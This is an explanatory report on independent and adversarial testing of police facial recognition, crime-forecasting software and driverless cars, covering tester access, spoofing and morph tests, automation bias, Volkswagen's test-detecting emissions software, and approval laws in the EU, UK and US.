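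Testers may also fear prosecution. American law makes it a crime to access a computer without authorisation, and researchers worried that this covered breaking a website's terms of service, such as by creating fake accounts to check for racial discrimination. A federal court held in *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020) that breaking such terms was not in itself a crime under that law. In 2022 the Department of Justice told prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. That policy covers the search for security flaws, so a test for racial bias might fall outside it. It also does not stop a company from suing, and Washington's testing clause does not protect testers from lawsuits either.

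These protections matter most for products that outsiders can already access. Police systems usually run on the force's own equipment or behind a restricted login, so researchers still cannot test them even when they are safe from prosecution. A police force could solve much of this problem by refusing to buy any system under a contract that prevents it from giving outside testers access or publishing the results.

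### Secrecy, security and privacy

Makers object that access can expose trade secrets, help attackers and violate the privacy of people in the data, and that tests may be unfair. These concerns are reasonable, but most of them justify limiting how a tester works rather than refusing access.

Testing need not reveal trade secrets, as NIST's black-box tests show. For deeper inspection, Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors work at the maker's own site under confidentiality agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency already sends inspectors into nuclear facilities, where the secrets are more dangerous than those of facial recognition software. Auditors could also develop their tests on a mock version of the model, then have the maker run them on the real one. Casper and colleagues concede that nobody has yet designed a remote interface that is both fully secure and flexible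 enough for a rigorous audit, because some information an auditor might request could let someone reconstruct the model.

Confidentiality terms need limits too. The judge in the New York DNA case let the defence see the code only under a protective order, so other defendants could not read it. She lifted the order in 2017 at the request of the news organisation ProPublica. An agreement that keeps the code confidential but lets the tester publish faults would protect the maker's legitimate secrets without hiding errors from the people they affect.

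Keeping the test data secret stops makers from tuning their systems to it, but it also prevents others from checking the test. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) criticizes NIST because independent experts cannot examine its images for hidden flaws. A tester could release part of the data so that the maker and other experts can check the method, and keep the rest secret for retests.

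A maker could also recognise a tester's queries and treat them differently from ordinary ones. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) describes proposed defences, such as hiding the real test cases among many others or requiring a cryptographic proof that a model meets a fairness standard. It would be simpler for a police force that has bought the system to let the tester use its installed copy without telling the maker when.

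Privacy is the hardest objection to answer, because a fair test needs faces from every group, including small minorities. *Saving Face* (2020) discusses this tension between representing people in a test and protecting their privacy. In *Bridges*, deleting data on passers-by protected them but left the force unable to calculate error rates. Recruiting volunteers, as NPL did, costs more than using images the police already hold and limits the size of the test, but it lets a tester measure bias without keeping a record of everyone who walks down the street.

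## What should adversarial testing cover?

Adversarial testing searches for the conditions in which a system fails, whereas most of the tests described so far sample typical conditions, such as a day's passers-by or a month of driving. It can uncover failures that arise naturally but too rarely for ordinary tests to catch, such as a crash with a child who runs out from behind a van. It can also check whether a system withstands people who try to fool it, such as a wanted man who disguises his face, and whether a product behaves better in tests than in use.

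Adversarial tests can prove that a failure exists, but they seldom show how often it happens in ordinary use, because testers choose conditions likely to cause it. For example, if a car crashes in 30 of 100 staged emergencies, that does not mean it will crash on 30% of its trips.

### Searching simulated traffic for crashes

Simulators let testers stage crashes that are too dangerous or too rare to test on real roads. With one other vehicle, a tester can vary its speed and distance until the automated car hits it. With many vehicles, there are too many combinations to try, so researchers train software to drive the other cars and reward it for causing crashes.

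In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained software to make an automated car crash by controlling the eight vehicles nearest to it. Every tenth of a second, the software could make each vehicle change lanes, brake or accelerate. It earned 20 points if the automated car crashed and nothing otherwise. At first it learned nothing useful, because almost all of its training data came from uneventful driving. When the researchers discarded the 99.3% of moments that posed no danger, it learned to cause crashes. In one, the automated car swerved to avoid a vehicle cutting in and hit another beside it. In another, three vehicles boxed the automated car in.

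In a simulation, other cars can work together to trap the vehicle being tested and cause a crash. Real drivers seldom do this, and perhaps nobody could have escaped. Before treating a simulated crash as a fault, testers need to ask whether a careful human driver could have avoided it and whether the situation is likely on real roads.

### From staged crashes to a crash rate

If testers know how often each situation occurs on real roads, they can turn staged crashes into an estimate of the real crash rate. The method, importance sampling, makes dangerous situations more common in the simulation and then gives each crash less weight to compensate:

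estimated crash rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *c*ᵢ × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *n* is the number of simulated trips and *x*ᵢ is the traffic on trip *i*. If the car crashes on that trip, *c*ᵢ is 1, and otherwise it is 0. The probability of that traffic is *p* on real roads and *q* in the simulation.

Suppose another car cuts in dangerously on one trip in 10,000, and the automated car crashes in 2% of those cases and never otherwise. Its true crash rate is two per million trips, so 10,000 ordinary simulated trips would almost certainly produce no crash. The tester instead makes a car cut in on half of the trips and sees about 100 crashes. To correct for the extra cut-ins, the tester gives each crash a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002. The weights add up to 0.02, and dividing by 10,000 trips gives the correct rate of two per million. Ordinary simulation would need about 50 million trips to produce as many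 crashes.

The estimate is accurate only if *p* is. If cars cut in twice as often as the tester assumed, the true crash rate is twice the estimate. The simulation must also include every kind of situation in which the car could crash. If it has no flooded roads, it cannot count crashes on them, however many trips it runs. For cars that can fail in several ways, *Test Against High-Dimensional Uncertainties* (2022) describes finding the most likely dangerous situation of each kind and sampling around all of them.

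Feng and colleagues trained simulated traffic to drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move at selected moments. On a two-lane highway, the automated car crashed in 0.32% of 400-metre tests, about 20,000 times as often as in ordinary simulated traffic. After weighting to correct for the added dangerous moves, the crash rate matched the rate in ordinary simulated traffic. The table gives the number of tests needed to estimate the crash rate to within 30%.

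| Setting | Ordinary traffic | Adversarial traffic | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated two-lane highway, 400 m | 190 million | 91,000 | 2,100 times |
| Simulated three-lane highway, 25 km | 1.7 million | 1,800 | 940 times |
| Simulated roundabout | 8.9 million | 3,760 | 2,370 times |
| Real car on a highway test track | 25 million | 156 | 160,000 times |
| Real car on an urban test track | 21 million | 117 | 180,000 times |

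These speed-ups don't count the work of training the traffic. More importantly, the crash rates that agreed both came from simulations, so the agreement confirms that the weighting works but not that the simulated drivers behave like real ones. The track tests used a real car running the open-source system Autoware, but the other vehicles existed only in software, so the tests were a weak check on whether the car's cameras and lidar would detect real vehicles. Feng and colleagues also varied only the traffic and the shape of the road, not the weather.

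Testers can check a simulator by restaging its scenarios on a track with physical obstacles. When Fremont and colleagues did this in 2020 with a dummy pedestrian, most, but not all, of the cases that were dangerous in simulation were also dangerous on the track. Testers should also restage some of the cases that the car passed in simulation, because a real danger that the simulator misses could kill someone, while a false alarm wastes engineers' time.

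### Look-alikes, disguises and altered photographs

For facial recognition, hard cases include poor pictures and people who look alike. A tester can darken, blur or shrink good pictures in steps to find where errors start to rise, then tell police not to search with anything worse. Look-alikes need a separate test because standard tests often pair people at random, whereas a database search returns the most similar faces.

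The US Department of Homeland Security used look-alikes to test 16 systems that compare a selfie with an identity document. On the median system, false matches were about 11 times as common between people of similar demographics as between randomly chosen people, according to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*. Only seven of the 16 kept the rate acceptable, according to Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field*. Shufti, one of the best performers, had 50 false matches in 250,000 such comparisons and called this "strong impostor resistance". That is true for checking one selfie, but at the same rate, a search through 5,000 similar faces would return about one wrong person.

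People may also try to deceive the camera, for example with a mask or a picture of someone else. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10* (Ngan, Grother and Hom, 2023) reports NIST's tests of 82 algorithms designed to detect such deception, using about 20,000 images of attempted deception and 21,000 genuine ones. NIST tested impersonation, in which someone pretends to be another person, separately from evasion, in which someone tries not to be recognised. The table shows the share of attempts that the best algorithm missed when it wrongly flagged 1% of genuine images.

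| Method of deception | Missed, impersonation | Missed, evasion |
|---|---|---|
| Printed photo or screen, edges visible | 0% | 0.9% |
| Printed photo or screen, edges hidden | 0.5% | 6% |
| Flexible silicone mask | 0% | 5% |
| Undisclosed type 1 | 7% | 13% |
| Undisclosed type 4 | 13% | 62% |
| Undisclosed type 7 | 1.2% | 14% |

No single product achieved all of these results, because different algorithms did best on different methods. The perfect score on silicone masks comes from 207 images, so by the rule of three the true miss rate could be more than 1%. Evasion was harder to detect in every row, and it matters most for police cameras because a wanted person tries to go unnoticed. The images showed one cooperative person facing a fixed camera, so results on a crowded street would probably be worse.

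Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable* covers newer Department of Homeland Security tests of spoof detection. Twelve systems were passive, judging only the picture, and six were active, requiring the user to do something, such as turn their head. Only one passive system, made by Paravision, met the department's limit for missed attacks, missing 1.7%. Three active systems also met the limit, but street cameras can't use active detection because it needs the cooperation of the person being scanned.

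One active system missed no attacks but rejected about 6% of genuine users, more than the 5% allowed. It probably belongs to Aware, which announced zero successful attacks in the active test. The department publishes results without vendors' names, so a buyer who sees only the announcement may not learn about the rejection rate.

People can also deceive facial recognition before they reach a camera by submitting a morph, a photograph that blends two people's faces into one that resembles both. If a passport office accepts it, both people may be able to travel on the same passport, as Ngan and Grother (2025) explain in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) MORPH 4B*. A police search of passport photographs could also lead to the wrong one of the two.

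A high accuracy rank is no evidence that a face matcher resists deception. Leading makers' matching algorithms miss far fewer people than they did seven years ago but are hardly any better at resisting morphs, which blend pictures of two people, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sees biometrics developers closing in on operational morph detection*. NIST's *FATE MORPH* counts a matcher as fooled when both people match the blended picture. This test is difficult because the picture resembles both people, and a matcher has to tolerate some difference between photographs of the same person.

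Separate software tries to detect morphs. NIST reported in August 2025 that, with 1% of genuine photographs wrongly flagged, the best detectors that examine only the suspect photograph catch up to 100% of morphs made with software represented in their training data, but well below 40% of those made with unfamiliar software. Detectors that also have a second, genuine photograph of the person are more consistent, catching 72% to 90% of morphs in the best cases.

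Whether a detector is useful also depends on how common morphs are, which nobody knows. Suppose one passport application in 10,000 contains a morph. A detector that catches 72% of morphs and wrongly flags 1% of genuine photographs would raise about 139 false alarms for every morph it caught. Importance sampling cannot supply the missing frequency, because the frequency of deception is not stable. Attackers switch to whatever works, so a method that is rare today could become common once people learn that detectors miss it.

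### Misleading the operator

Police forces rely on officers to reject wrong matches, so an adversarial test should include wrong matches that might convince them. Psychologists have run experiments of this kind, mostly with members of the public. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people 78 pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds each. Participants decided whether each pair showed the same person, then saw a simulated recognition system's answer and could change their minds. The system gave the wrong answer for six pairs, and participants knew that it was right 92.3% of the time.

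The system's advice raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%. Participants would have scored 92.3% if they had always accepted it, so they must have overruled many correct answers. On the six pairs the system got wrong, seeing its answer reduced their accuracy by 31% to 45%, depending on how long they had seen the faces. They switched to the wrong answer 33% of the time when they had first been guessing, but only 6.7% of the time when they had felt sure.

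These percentages do not measure how often police make such mistakes. The participants were untrained, and the faces had disappeared before they saw the system's answer, while an officer can keep looking and seek other evidence. The system's errors were also on pairs that were difficult for a real algorithm. But other experiments have found the same bias, and *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* concludes from the few studies so far that people and algorithms work together far from ideally.

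Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, found that an earlier decision swayed 376 volunteers equally whether they thought it came from a computer or a person. A second officer who knows the first officer's decision is therefore not an independent check. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that this influence grew when masks made faces harder to compare, which suggests that officers may rely on the software most when it is least reliable.

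In live facial recognition, officers see only pairs of faces that the software has already matched, so they know its answer before they judge. A tester could measure how this affects their judgement by giving officers a mix of matched and unmatched pairs and telling only half of the officers which pairs the software had matched. Hua and colleagues note that combining separate judgements by people and algorithms can be more accurate than either alone. A police force could apply this by having an officer judge some pairs before learning the software's answer.

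### Simulated cities for crime forecasts

Testers can't check a crime forecast against all the crime that happened, because police records omit unreported crime. In a simulated city, they can set how much crime each district has, hide some of it from the software and check where the software sends patrols. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017) used a very simple simulation of this kind, an urn model of patrols in two districts.

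Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova built a larger version in 2021, based on Bogotá. Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026) describe how it worked in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*. The researchers generated artificial crimes, set the number in each district to match how often its residents were victims, and treated these as the true crimes. They then removed the share that victims in each district would not have reported and gave the rest to two forecasting methods, a simple moving average and a model resembling PredPol's. Both predicted fewer hot spots in districts with low reporting, regardless of how much true crime those districts had.

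If district A has 100 crimes and residents report 40% of them, the police record 40. If district B has 60 crimes and residents report 80%, the police record 48. Software that ranks districts by recorded crime will put B first, even though A has more crime. Leaving out drug crime, as PredPol did, would not prevent this error, since the Bogotá simulation produced it using only victims' reports.

Testers can also distort real crime records. The PredPol co-founder Jeffrey Brantingham deleted or added between 2% and 20% of crimes to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade incidents. He found that adding 10% noticeably changed the model's estimates, while deletions had to be substantial to do so. His test measured changes in the model's internal numbers, not in which streets got patrols, and he had an interest in the result. A better test would distort reporting by residents and recording by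 police separately, since either can differ between neighbourhoods. *Improving the Fairness of Deep-Learning, Short-term Crime Prediction with Under-reporting-aware Models* (2024) combines the two because local police data rarely separate them.

Another useful test is to run a predictive policing system on a city with no hot spots. In 2022 Chapman and colleagues spread crime randomly and evenly over a simulated area, and after 48 days PredPol's method had produced hot spots. None formed when they removed the feedback from patrols. They attributed the hot spots to the model's assumptions, but Semsar and colleagues object that police went only to the ten top-ranked places, so crime would have appeared to cluster there under any ranking.

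Semsar and colleagues ran a 300-day simulation of policing in Baltimore. In it, predictive policing was fairer and more accurate than traditional hot spot policing, but its bias grew faster, so it might have become less fair in a longer simulation. In some cases it sent more officers to White neighbourhoods, whereas the Oakland simulation predicted heavier policing of Black residents. A police force therefore cannot rely on a simulation of another city.

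A simulation cannot show how biased the crime forecasts are in the real city, because the result depends on the reporting rates that the tester assumes. But testers can try a range of plausible rates and see which conclusions hold for all of them. *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes also checking the real records by comparing each area's pattern of reports with those of similar areas. Testers could then look more closely at areas with unusual patterns, though an unusual pattern would not prove that crimes were missing from the records.

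### How Volkswagen's cars recognised their test

All of these tests assume that a system behaves the same way whether or not someone is testing it, but Volkswagen's diesel cars behaved differently during tests. American regulators tested cars on rollers in a laboratory, following a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen's software detected these tests from signals such as steering wheel position, speed and air pressure. It ran the emissions controls fully during a test but cut them back on the road, where the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs.

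The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to measure emissions from two diesel Volkswagens and a diesel BMW on ordinary roads, using portable equipment. Both Volkswagens met the legal limit in the laboratory, but on the road one emitted 15 to 35 times the limit and the other 5 to 20 times. The BMW mostly stayed within the limit on the road, which suggested that road conditions alone could not explain the Volkswagens' results.

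The engineers had found a discrepancy but not its cause. After they published their results in May 2014, Volkswagen blamed technical problems and recalled cars for a software update. California's regulator tested the updated cars and still found high emissions. The company admitted the deception in September 2015, after regulators refused to approve its diesel models for the next year without an explanation. By then, about 11 million cars worldwide had the software used in the deception.

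The university's engineers did not need Volkswagen's code or permission, because anyone could obtain one of its cars and drive it. But they could not have forced the company to explain the discrepancy, whereas regulators could keep its new cars off the market.

### Tests that makers cannot prepare for

A product can do better in tests than in use without any deception. The morph detectors that did badly on morphs made with unfamiliar software had simply learned from the examples available. A driving system tuned on a published set of track tests may likewise do well on them but badly on slight variations.

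Hidden tests help with both problems. NIST kept its images secret and also withheld the methods of deception in its spoofing test, to discourage developers from tuning their software to those methods. But developers find it harder to fix a weakness they can't examine. NIST's compromise was to give each developer a report card and to reveal a method once several developers could detect it well. A vehicle tester could similarly announce that the test will include pedestrians at night, but keep their positions, speeds and clothing secret and change them each time.

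Unannounced tests make it harder for a maker to prepare a special version or send its best engineers. After the Volkswagen case, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it might test any car under conditions that drivers could reasonably expect to meet in normal use. A police force could let a tester send volunteers past its cameras without telling the operators or the software maker when. The volunteers would still need to consent, and the watchlist would have to show that they were volunteers once an officer decided to act, so that nobody detained them. Testers could book ordinary rides in a driverless taxi to observe routine driving, but they should stage dangerous situations on a closed track.

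Testers can also compare laboratory results with results in service. A large gap deserves investigation but does not prove cheating. The gap between Corsight's two British results, for example, could come from the pictures or the equipment. To find the cause, testers can run the same product in both settings, as the West Virginia engineers did, then change one condition at a time until the gap disappears.

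## What do laws require before rollout?

Most laws require much less than the tests described so far. As of December 2026, no EU-wide, British or American federal law in force requires an independent test of police facial recognition before officers use it. EU rules that could involve an outside assessor do not apply until December 2027, and Britain has only announced its plans. Checks on driverless cars are stricter in Europe, where an authority must approve the cars, than in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own.

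| What the rules cover | Who tests before use | Who approves | What the public can see | After rollout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police face recognition, EU (from December 2027) | The maker | A regulator, or the maker if it follows official standards | Little, because police entries in the EU register are secret | The maker monitors; a major change needs a new assessment |
| Police risk scores for individuals, EU (from December 2027) | The maker | The maker | Little, for the same reason | The maker monitors; a major change needs a new assessment |
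| Police biometrics, UK (planned) | An independent tester | Undecided | Undecided | A watchdog can seek an injunction |
| High-impact AI in US federal agencies | The agency | The agency | A yearly inventory | The agency monitors |
| Cars, US | The maker | Nobody | Crash reports and recalls | The regulator can investigate and order a recall |
| Driverless vehicles, EU | The maker and an official test service | A national authority | Few test results | The maker reports incidents; the authority can withdraw approval |
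| Driverless vehicles, Britain (not fully in force) | The maker, with government checks | The transport secretary | A yearly safety report | The government can fine the company or suspend approval |

### Europe's AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 classes many police systems as "high-risk". Before selling one, the maker must show that it meets requirements such as accuracy, data quality and human oversight. Article 43 of the Act sets out who checks this, which depends on the type of system.

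The maker of software that scores people assesses it without an outside body. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* gives the example of a tool that estimates the risk of domestic violence from police reports and earlier incidents. Such tools resemble the violence-risk tools whose designers reported odds ratios twice as high as outsiders did. The Commission can extend outside assessment to such tools later.

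The Act may not require even the developer to assess software that predicts where crime will happen. Its list of high-risk police uses covers judgements about people and evidence, so software that only ranks streets, as PredPol's did, appears to fall outside the list.

The EU AI Act requires more scrutiny of face recognition. An outside assessor, called a notified body, must check the product unless the maker has fully applied official EU standards, in which case the maker may assess itself. The maker can usually choose its assessor, as Gujarat's factories chose their auditors, but the assessor must be a public regulator if the system is meant for police, immigration or asylum authorities.

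This special rule matters only if an outside assessment takes place. Once official standards exist, a maker that follows them can assess its own police face recognition instead. The standards are late, so the outside assessment may become optional at about the time the rules take effect. The regulator would often be the data protection authority. Britain's equivalent, the ICO, audited police forces without measuring how often their software was wrong.

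An outside assessor also mainly reads documents about the product and the maker's quality controls. It can examine the training and test data, ask for more tests, and run its own if the maker's are unsatisfactory. It can inspect the model itself only after other reasonable methods have failed. The assessor does not have to try the system on a street or watch officers use it.

A system needs a new assessment after a substantial modification, but not after changes it makes by learning within limits the maker set out in advance. The text of the Act on SpringLex allows police to start using a system before anyone has assessed it if there is an urgent threat to life or public security, provided they request authorisation during or soon after the use. If the authorities refuse, the police must stop using the system and discard the results.

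### What the EU bans, and when the rules start

The EU's AI Act has banned some uses since February 2025. *Prohibited practices*, an overview by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, lists predictions of whether an individual will commit a crime that are based solely on profiling or personality traits. Tools that support a human judgement already based on facts linked to a crime can remain legal. The Act also bans building face databases by indiscriminately scraping pictures from security cameras or, as Clearview did, from the internet.

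In the EU, police may not use live facial recognition in public places, with some exceptions. According to the European Commission's *Recital 33*, they may use it to look for missing people and certain crime victims, to prevent threats to life or terrorist attacks, and to find suspects in listed crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years. National law must permit the use, and a court or independent authority must normally approve it first. The court or authority decides only whether the search is justified and does not assess whether the software works.

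The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that the Act's ban applies only if a system identifies people remotely, in real time, in a publicly accessible space and for law enforcement. A search of stored images, such as the ones British police forces run on the Police National Database, would therefore fall under the high-risk rules.

Those rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. Nine days before that, the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed them to 2 December 2027. The regulation attributes the delay to late standards, the slow creation of national authorities and a heavier compliance burden than expected.

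The delay will last longer for many police systems. If a maker sells one unit of a model before December 2027, it can keep selling that model without an assessment until the design changes significantly. This gives makers a reason to launch products before the deadline. Public authorities and their suppliers have until 2 August 2030 to comply, so a police force could buy one of these unassessed systems in 2028 and use it for two years.

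A change in the 2026 law should make testing easier by letting makers and users of AI process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. This partly addresses the difficulty in the *Bridges* case, where South Wales Police had deleted the data needed to compare error rates. But users are not required to test for bias.

The Act also normally requires a maker to get informed consent before testing a high-risk system on the public in real conditions. Police trials can go ahead without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but then the trial must not harm participants, and the tester must delete their data afterwards. London's early trials would probably have broken the rule against harm, since officers stopped people whom the cameras had misidentified.

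### Britain's planned watchdog

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced that police technologies must be "rigorously and independently tested" for bias by age, sex and race. A new watchdog will advise on standards and, in extreme cases, could ask a court to stop a force from using a technology. The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) adds that the law will cover other public bodies as well as the police, and that the watchdog will take over the work of existing oversight bodies.

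The government has not said who will do the testing, what error rates will be acceptable or whether a police force must wait for the results. It has not put the bill before Parliament either. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, broadly supports the plan. In his *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition consultation response* (2026), he asks who will decide whether a particular technology works well enough, and whether the watchdog will have enough money and expertise.

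The Home Office is spending £11 million to triple the number of live facial recognition vans before these questions are answered. It says it has "independently tested" a new algorithm for retrospective searches and found it "highly accurate and without bias", but its announcement doesn't name the tester or give error rates. The Home Office is promoting the technology, so a test it ran itself would not be independent, and no test can prove that an algorithm is completely free of bias.

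The same announcement reports that a pilot of fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, led to 173 arrests and that crime there fell 10.5% from the year before. Without figures for similar areas that had no cameras, nobody can tell how much of the fall the cameras caused. A law that requires tests for bias would not provide that evidence, because software can treat every group equally and still not reduce crime.

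The government's police reforms also include PoliceAI, a national centre to develop and test AI tools for police forces. Central testing makes sense because the 43 forces in England and Wales cannot each employ specialists, and it could have kept Essex from relying on its supplier. But a centre that vouches for its own tools has a conflict of interest, as Boeing's engineers did, so the watchdog or an outside laboratory would need to repeat some of its tests.

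### ICE's face-scanning app

American federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, under guidance that the White House budget office issued in April 2025. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) quotes the definition, which covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. Agencies must also assess the likely impact, train staff, monitor for harm and offer a way to appeal. They had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using any system that didn't.

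Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began using a phone app called Mobile Fortify on 20 May 2025. Officers photograph someone's face or fingerprints, and the app sends the pictures to systems run by Customs and Border Protection, which uses software from NEC. Officers had been using the app for about eight months when the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which includes both agencies, published its inventory of AI systems in January 2026. The entry reproduced in DHS's *Mobile Fortify* describes the app as high-impact and already deployed, but lists ICE's testing, impact assessment, independent review and appeal process as "in-progress".

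This was probably within the guidance, because the deadline had not passed, but ICE still used the app on people on the street before it had finished the checks. Campaign groups said in EPIC's *Coalition Letter on ICE Mobile Fortify* (2025) that ICE had also not carried out a privacy impact assessment specifically for the app.

ICE's entry says the agency "did not train, test, or evaluate the AI models" and refers readers to CBP's entry. CBP may well have tested them for its own purposes. But Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC* notes that CBP presents these systems mainly as tools for borders and airports, where travellers usually face a fixed camera in good light. An officer's phone may take a much worse picture.

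A larger database also gives each search more chances to produce a false match. The news site 404 Media reported that the app draws on 200 million images, about 17 times as many as NIST's largest mugshot database. If comparisons were independent and each search covered every image, limiting false matches to 0.3% of searches would require a false match rate of about one in 67 billion comparisons. NIST's published results cannot show how the software performs at that scale.

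DHS updated its inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the deadline. The new version generally filled in the missing safeguards for high-impact systems, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). It also showed how an agency can avoid the requirements by changing a label:

- ICE reclassified a number plate reader as a pilot, although the tool had been operating since September 2025, and deleted the entries on its safeguards. Small, short pilots are exempt from most of the requirements.
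- CBP decided that an identity-checking app for travellers was not high-impact after all. It gave no reason and removed the information it had already published about managing the risks.

ICE also retired a tool that had scored noncitizens since 2019 on how likely they were to abscond. The deadline may have prompted this.

The guidance's main weakness is that each agency classifies its own systems, tests them and decides whether the results are good enough. Even the "independent review" can come from someone in the same agency who did not work on the system. The public inventory is useful, however, because without it outsiders would not have known that ICE was using the app before completing its tests.

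At the state level, Washington requires agencies to make sure outsiders can test their facial recognition, and a 2022 Virginia law sets a minimum accuracy for software used by local police. In NIST's tests, the software must have found at least 98% of true matches on one or more relevant sets of photographs, with minimal differences between demographic groups. This gives police an independent result before they buy. But a maker can rely on whichever relevant set its software does best on, and the 98% rule doesn't limit false positives.

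### How a driverless car gets approved

Under American self-certification, NHTSA sets standards for equipment such as brakes and airbags. It can test cars already on sale, investigate defects and order recalls. It also collects crash reports, which outsiders have used to check Waymo's figures. The system depends on someone noticing a fault once cars are on the road, as happened when Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses.

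States can add their own conditions. California's motor vehicle department issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, and another state agency licenses passenger services. The department relies largely on what companies certify and submit, so getting a permit is not equivalent to passing an independent driving test. But the state can quickly suspend a company's permits, as it did with Cruise.

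Europe's type approval procedure for driverless vehicles is in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), and works roughly as follows:

1. The maker applies to one country's approval authority and describes the system, including the roads, speeds and weather it can handle.
2. The authority audits the company's safety management, such as how it identifies hazards, controls software changes and learns from incidents.
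3. The maker submits its safety analysis and test results. The authority checks whether they cover the situations the vehicle is likely to meet.
4. If the maker relies on simulation, it must show that the simulator is realistic, for example by comparing its results with those from a track.
5. The authority, or a test service it appoints, runs its own tests on a track and on roads.
6. If the vehicle passes, the approval is valid across the EU, although national and local authorities still decide where driverless services may operate.
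7. The maker monitors the vehicles in use and reports safety problems. Changes that affect the approval need the authority's agreement.

The 2022 text gives an indicative safety target of one death per 10 million hours of operation. By the rule of three, showing this through driving alone would take 30 million hours without a death, or about 34 years for 100 cars running day and night. The authority's own road tests can cover only a small fraction of those hours, so approval depends heavily on whether the authority can find weaknesses in the maker's argument.

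On 24 June 2026 the United Nations' vehicle standards forum adopted rules for driverless cars, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). According to minutes on GlobalAutoRegs, the drafts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use than on tests with fixed pass marks. One text is for countries that use type approval. The other is a global technical regulation, which other countries can write into their own systems. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) summarises this regulation, which requires simulation, track tests and road tests.

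The type approval text is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) notified governments of the text on 30 July, and it will count as adopted after six months unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object. Countries that apply it will recognise each other's approvals, so manufacturers will not have to repeat the process, but they can also apply to whichever authority they expect to be easiest.

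Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a clearer standard. It requires the government's safety principles to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent" human drivers. This standard excludes the drunk and distracted drivers who are part of Waymo's benchmark. A company must take legal responsibility for how each approved vehicle drives. Giving the government false safety information, or withholding relevant information, can be a crime, so a company could be prosecuted for the kind of omission Cruise made in its first reports. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the full system working in the second half of 2027.

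### What breath testers and speed cameras have to pass

Police already use some machines that need approval first. Courts in Britain can accept a speed camera's record as evidence only if the government has approved that type of camera and the police have followed the conditions of the approval. Police forces therefore have a strong reason not to buy untested cameras, since they could not use the records to prosecute drivers.

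Breath testers are an example of a device with a fixed pass mark. A laboratory feeds the device gas containing a known amount of alcohol and compares the reading with the true value. In its 2012 model rules, the International Organization of Legal Metrology allows a new device an error of 0.020 milligrams per litre or 5%, whichever is greater. If the true value is 0.35 milligrams per litre, the device must show between 0.33 and 0.37. A device already in use may be out by 0.030 milligrams per litre or 7.5%. The laboratory also checks whether temperature or substances other than alcohol in the breath distort the reading.

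Facial recognition is harder to approve this way because its error rate depends on the watchlist, the camera and who walks past, so one laboratory test cannot establish the error rate on every street. Regulators should still set pass marks, but specify the test conditions. For instance, a regulator could require a maximum false positive rate at a stated watchlist size and repeat the test on each police force's own cameras.

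The legal incentive to test facial recognition is also weaker because a face match is normally only a lead, so prosecutors may never have to defend the software in court. An innocent person can be stopped or arrested long before a court would examine it.

Approval does not guarantee that a device works properly in use. New Jersey's Alcotest breath tester had a programming error that examiners found only when a court let them read the code. In December 2025 National Highways, which runs England's motorways, admitted that some cameras enforcing variable speed limits had wrongly recorded more than 2,000 cases of speeding since 2021. After an upgrade, some cameras were out of sync with the signs showing the limit, so they could measure speed correctly and still record a driver who had obeyed the sign as speeding.

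### Should approval come first?

Regulators mainly argue that prior approval stops bad products before they hurt anyone and gives the public a reason to trust the good ones. Webster argues in the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner's *BSCC Response to Home Office Consultation* that voluntary rules "cannot be relied upon to safeguard human rights".

Makers sometimes want approval rules too. The carmakers' association OICA welcomed the UN drafts, and techUK, which represents British technology companies, supports clear and consistent rules for facial recognition. One likely reason, given in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), is that common rules spare manufacturers from dealing with a different system in every country. An established company may also benefit if approval is too expensive for new competitors.

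The objections to requiring approval before rollout are mostly practical. Approval takes time, and people can die while a safer car is delayed. It also requires standards and skilled assessors, and the EU postponed its rules partly because it did not have these ready. Software changes faster than most authorities can reassess it. Manufacturers can also cheat even a thorough approval process, as Volkswagen did with its diesel cars. The FIA, a motoring federation, supports the UN rules but warns in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

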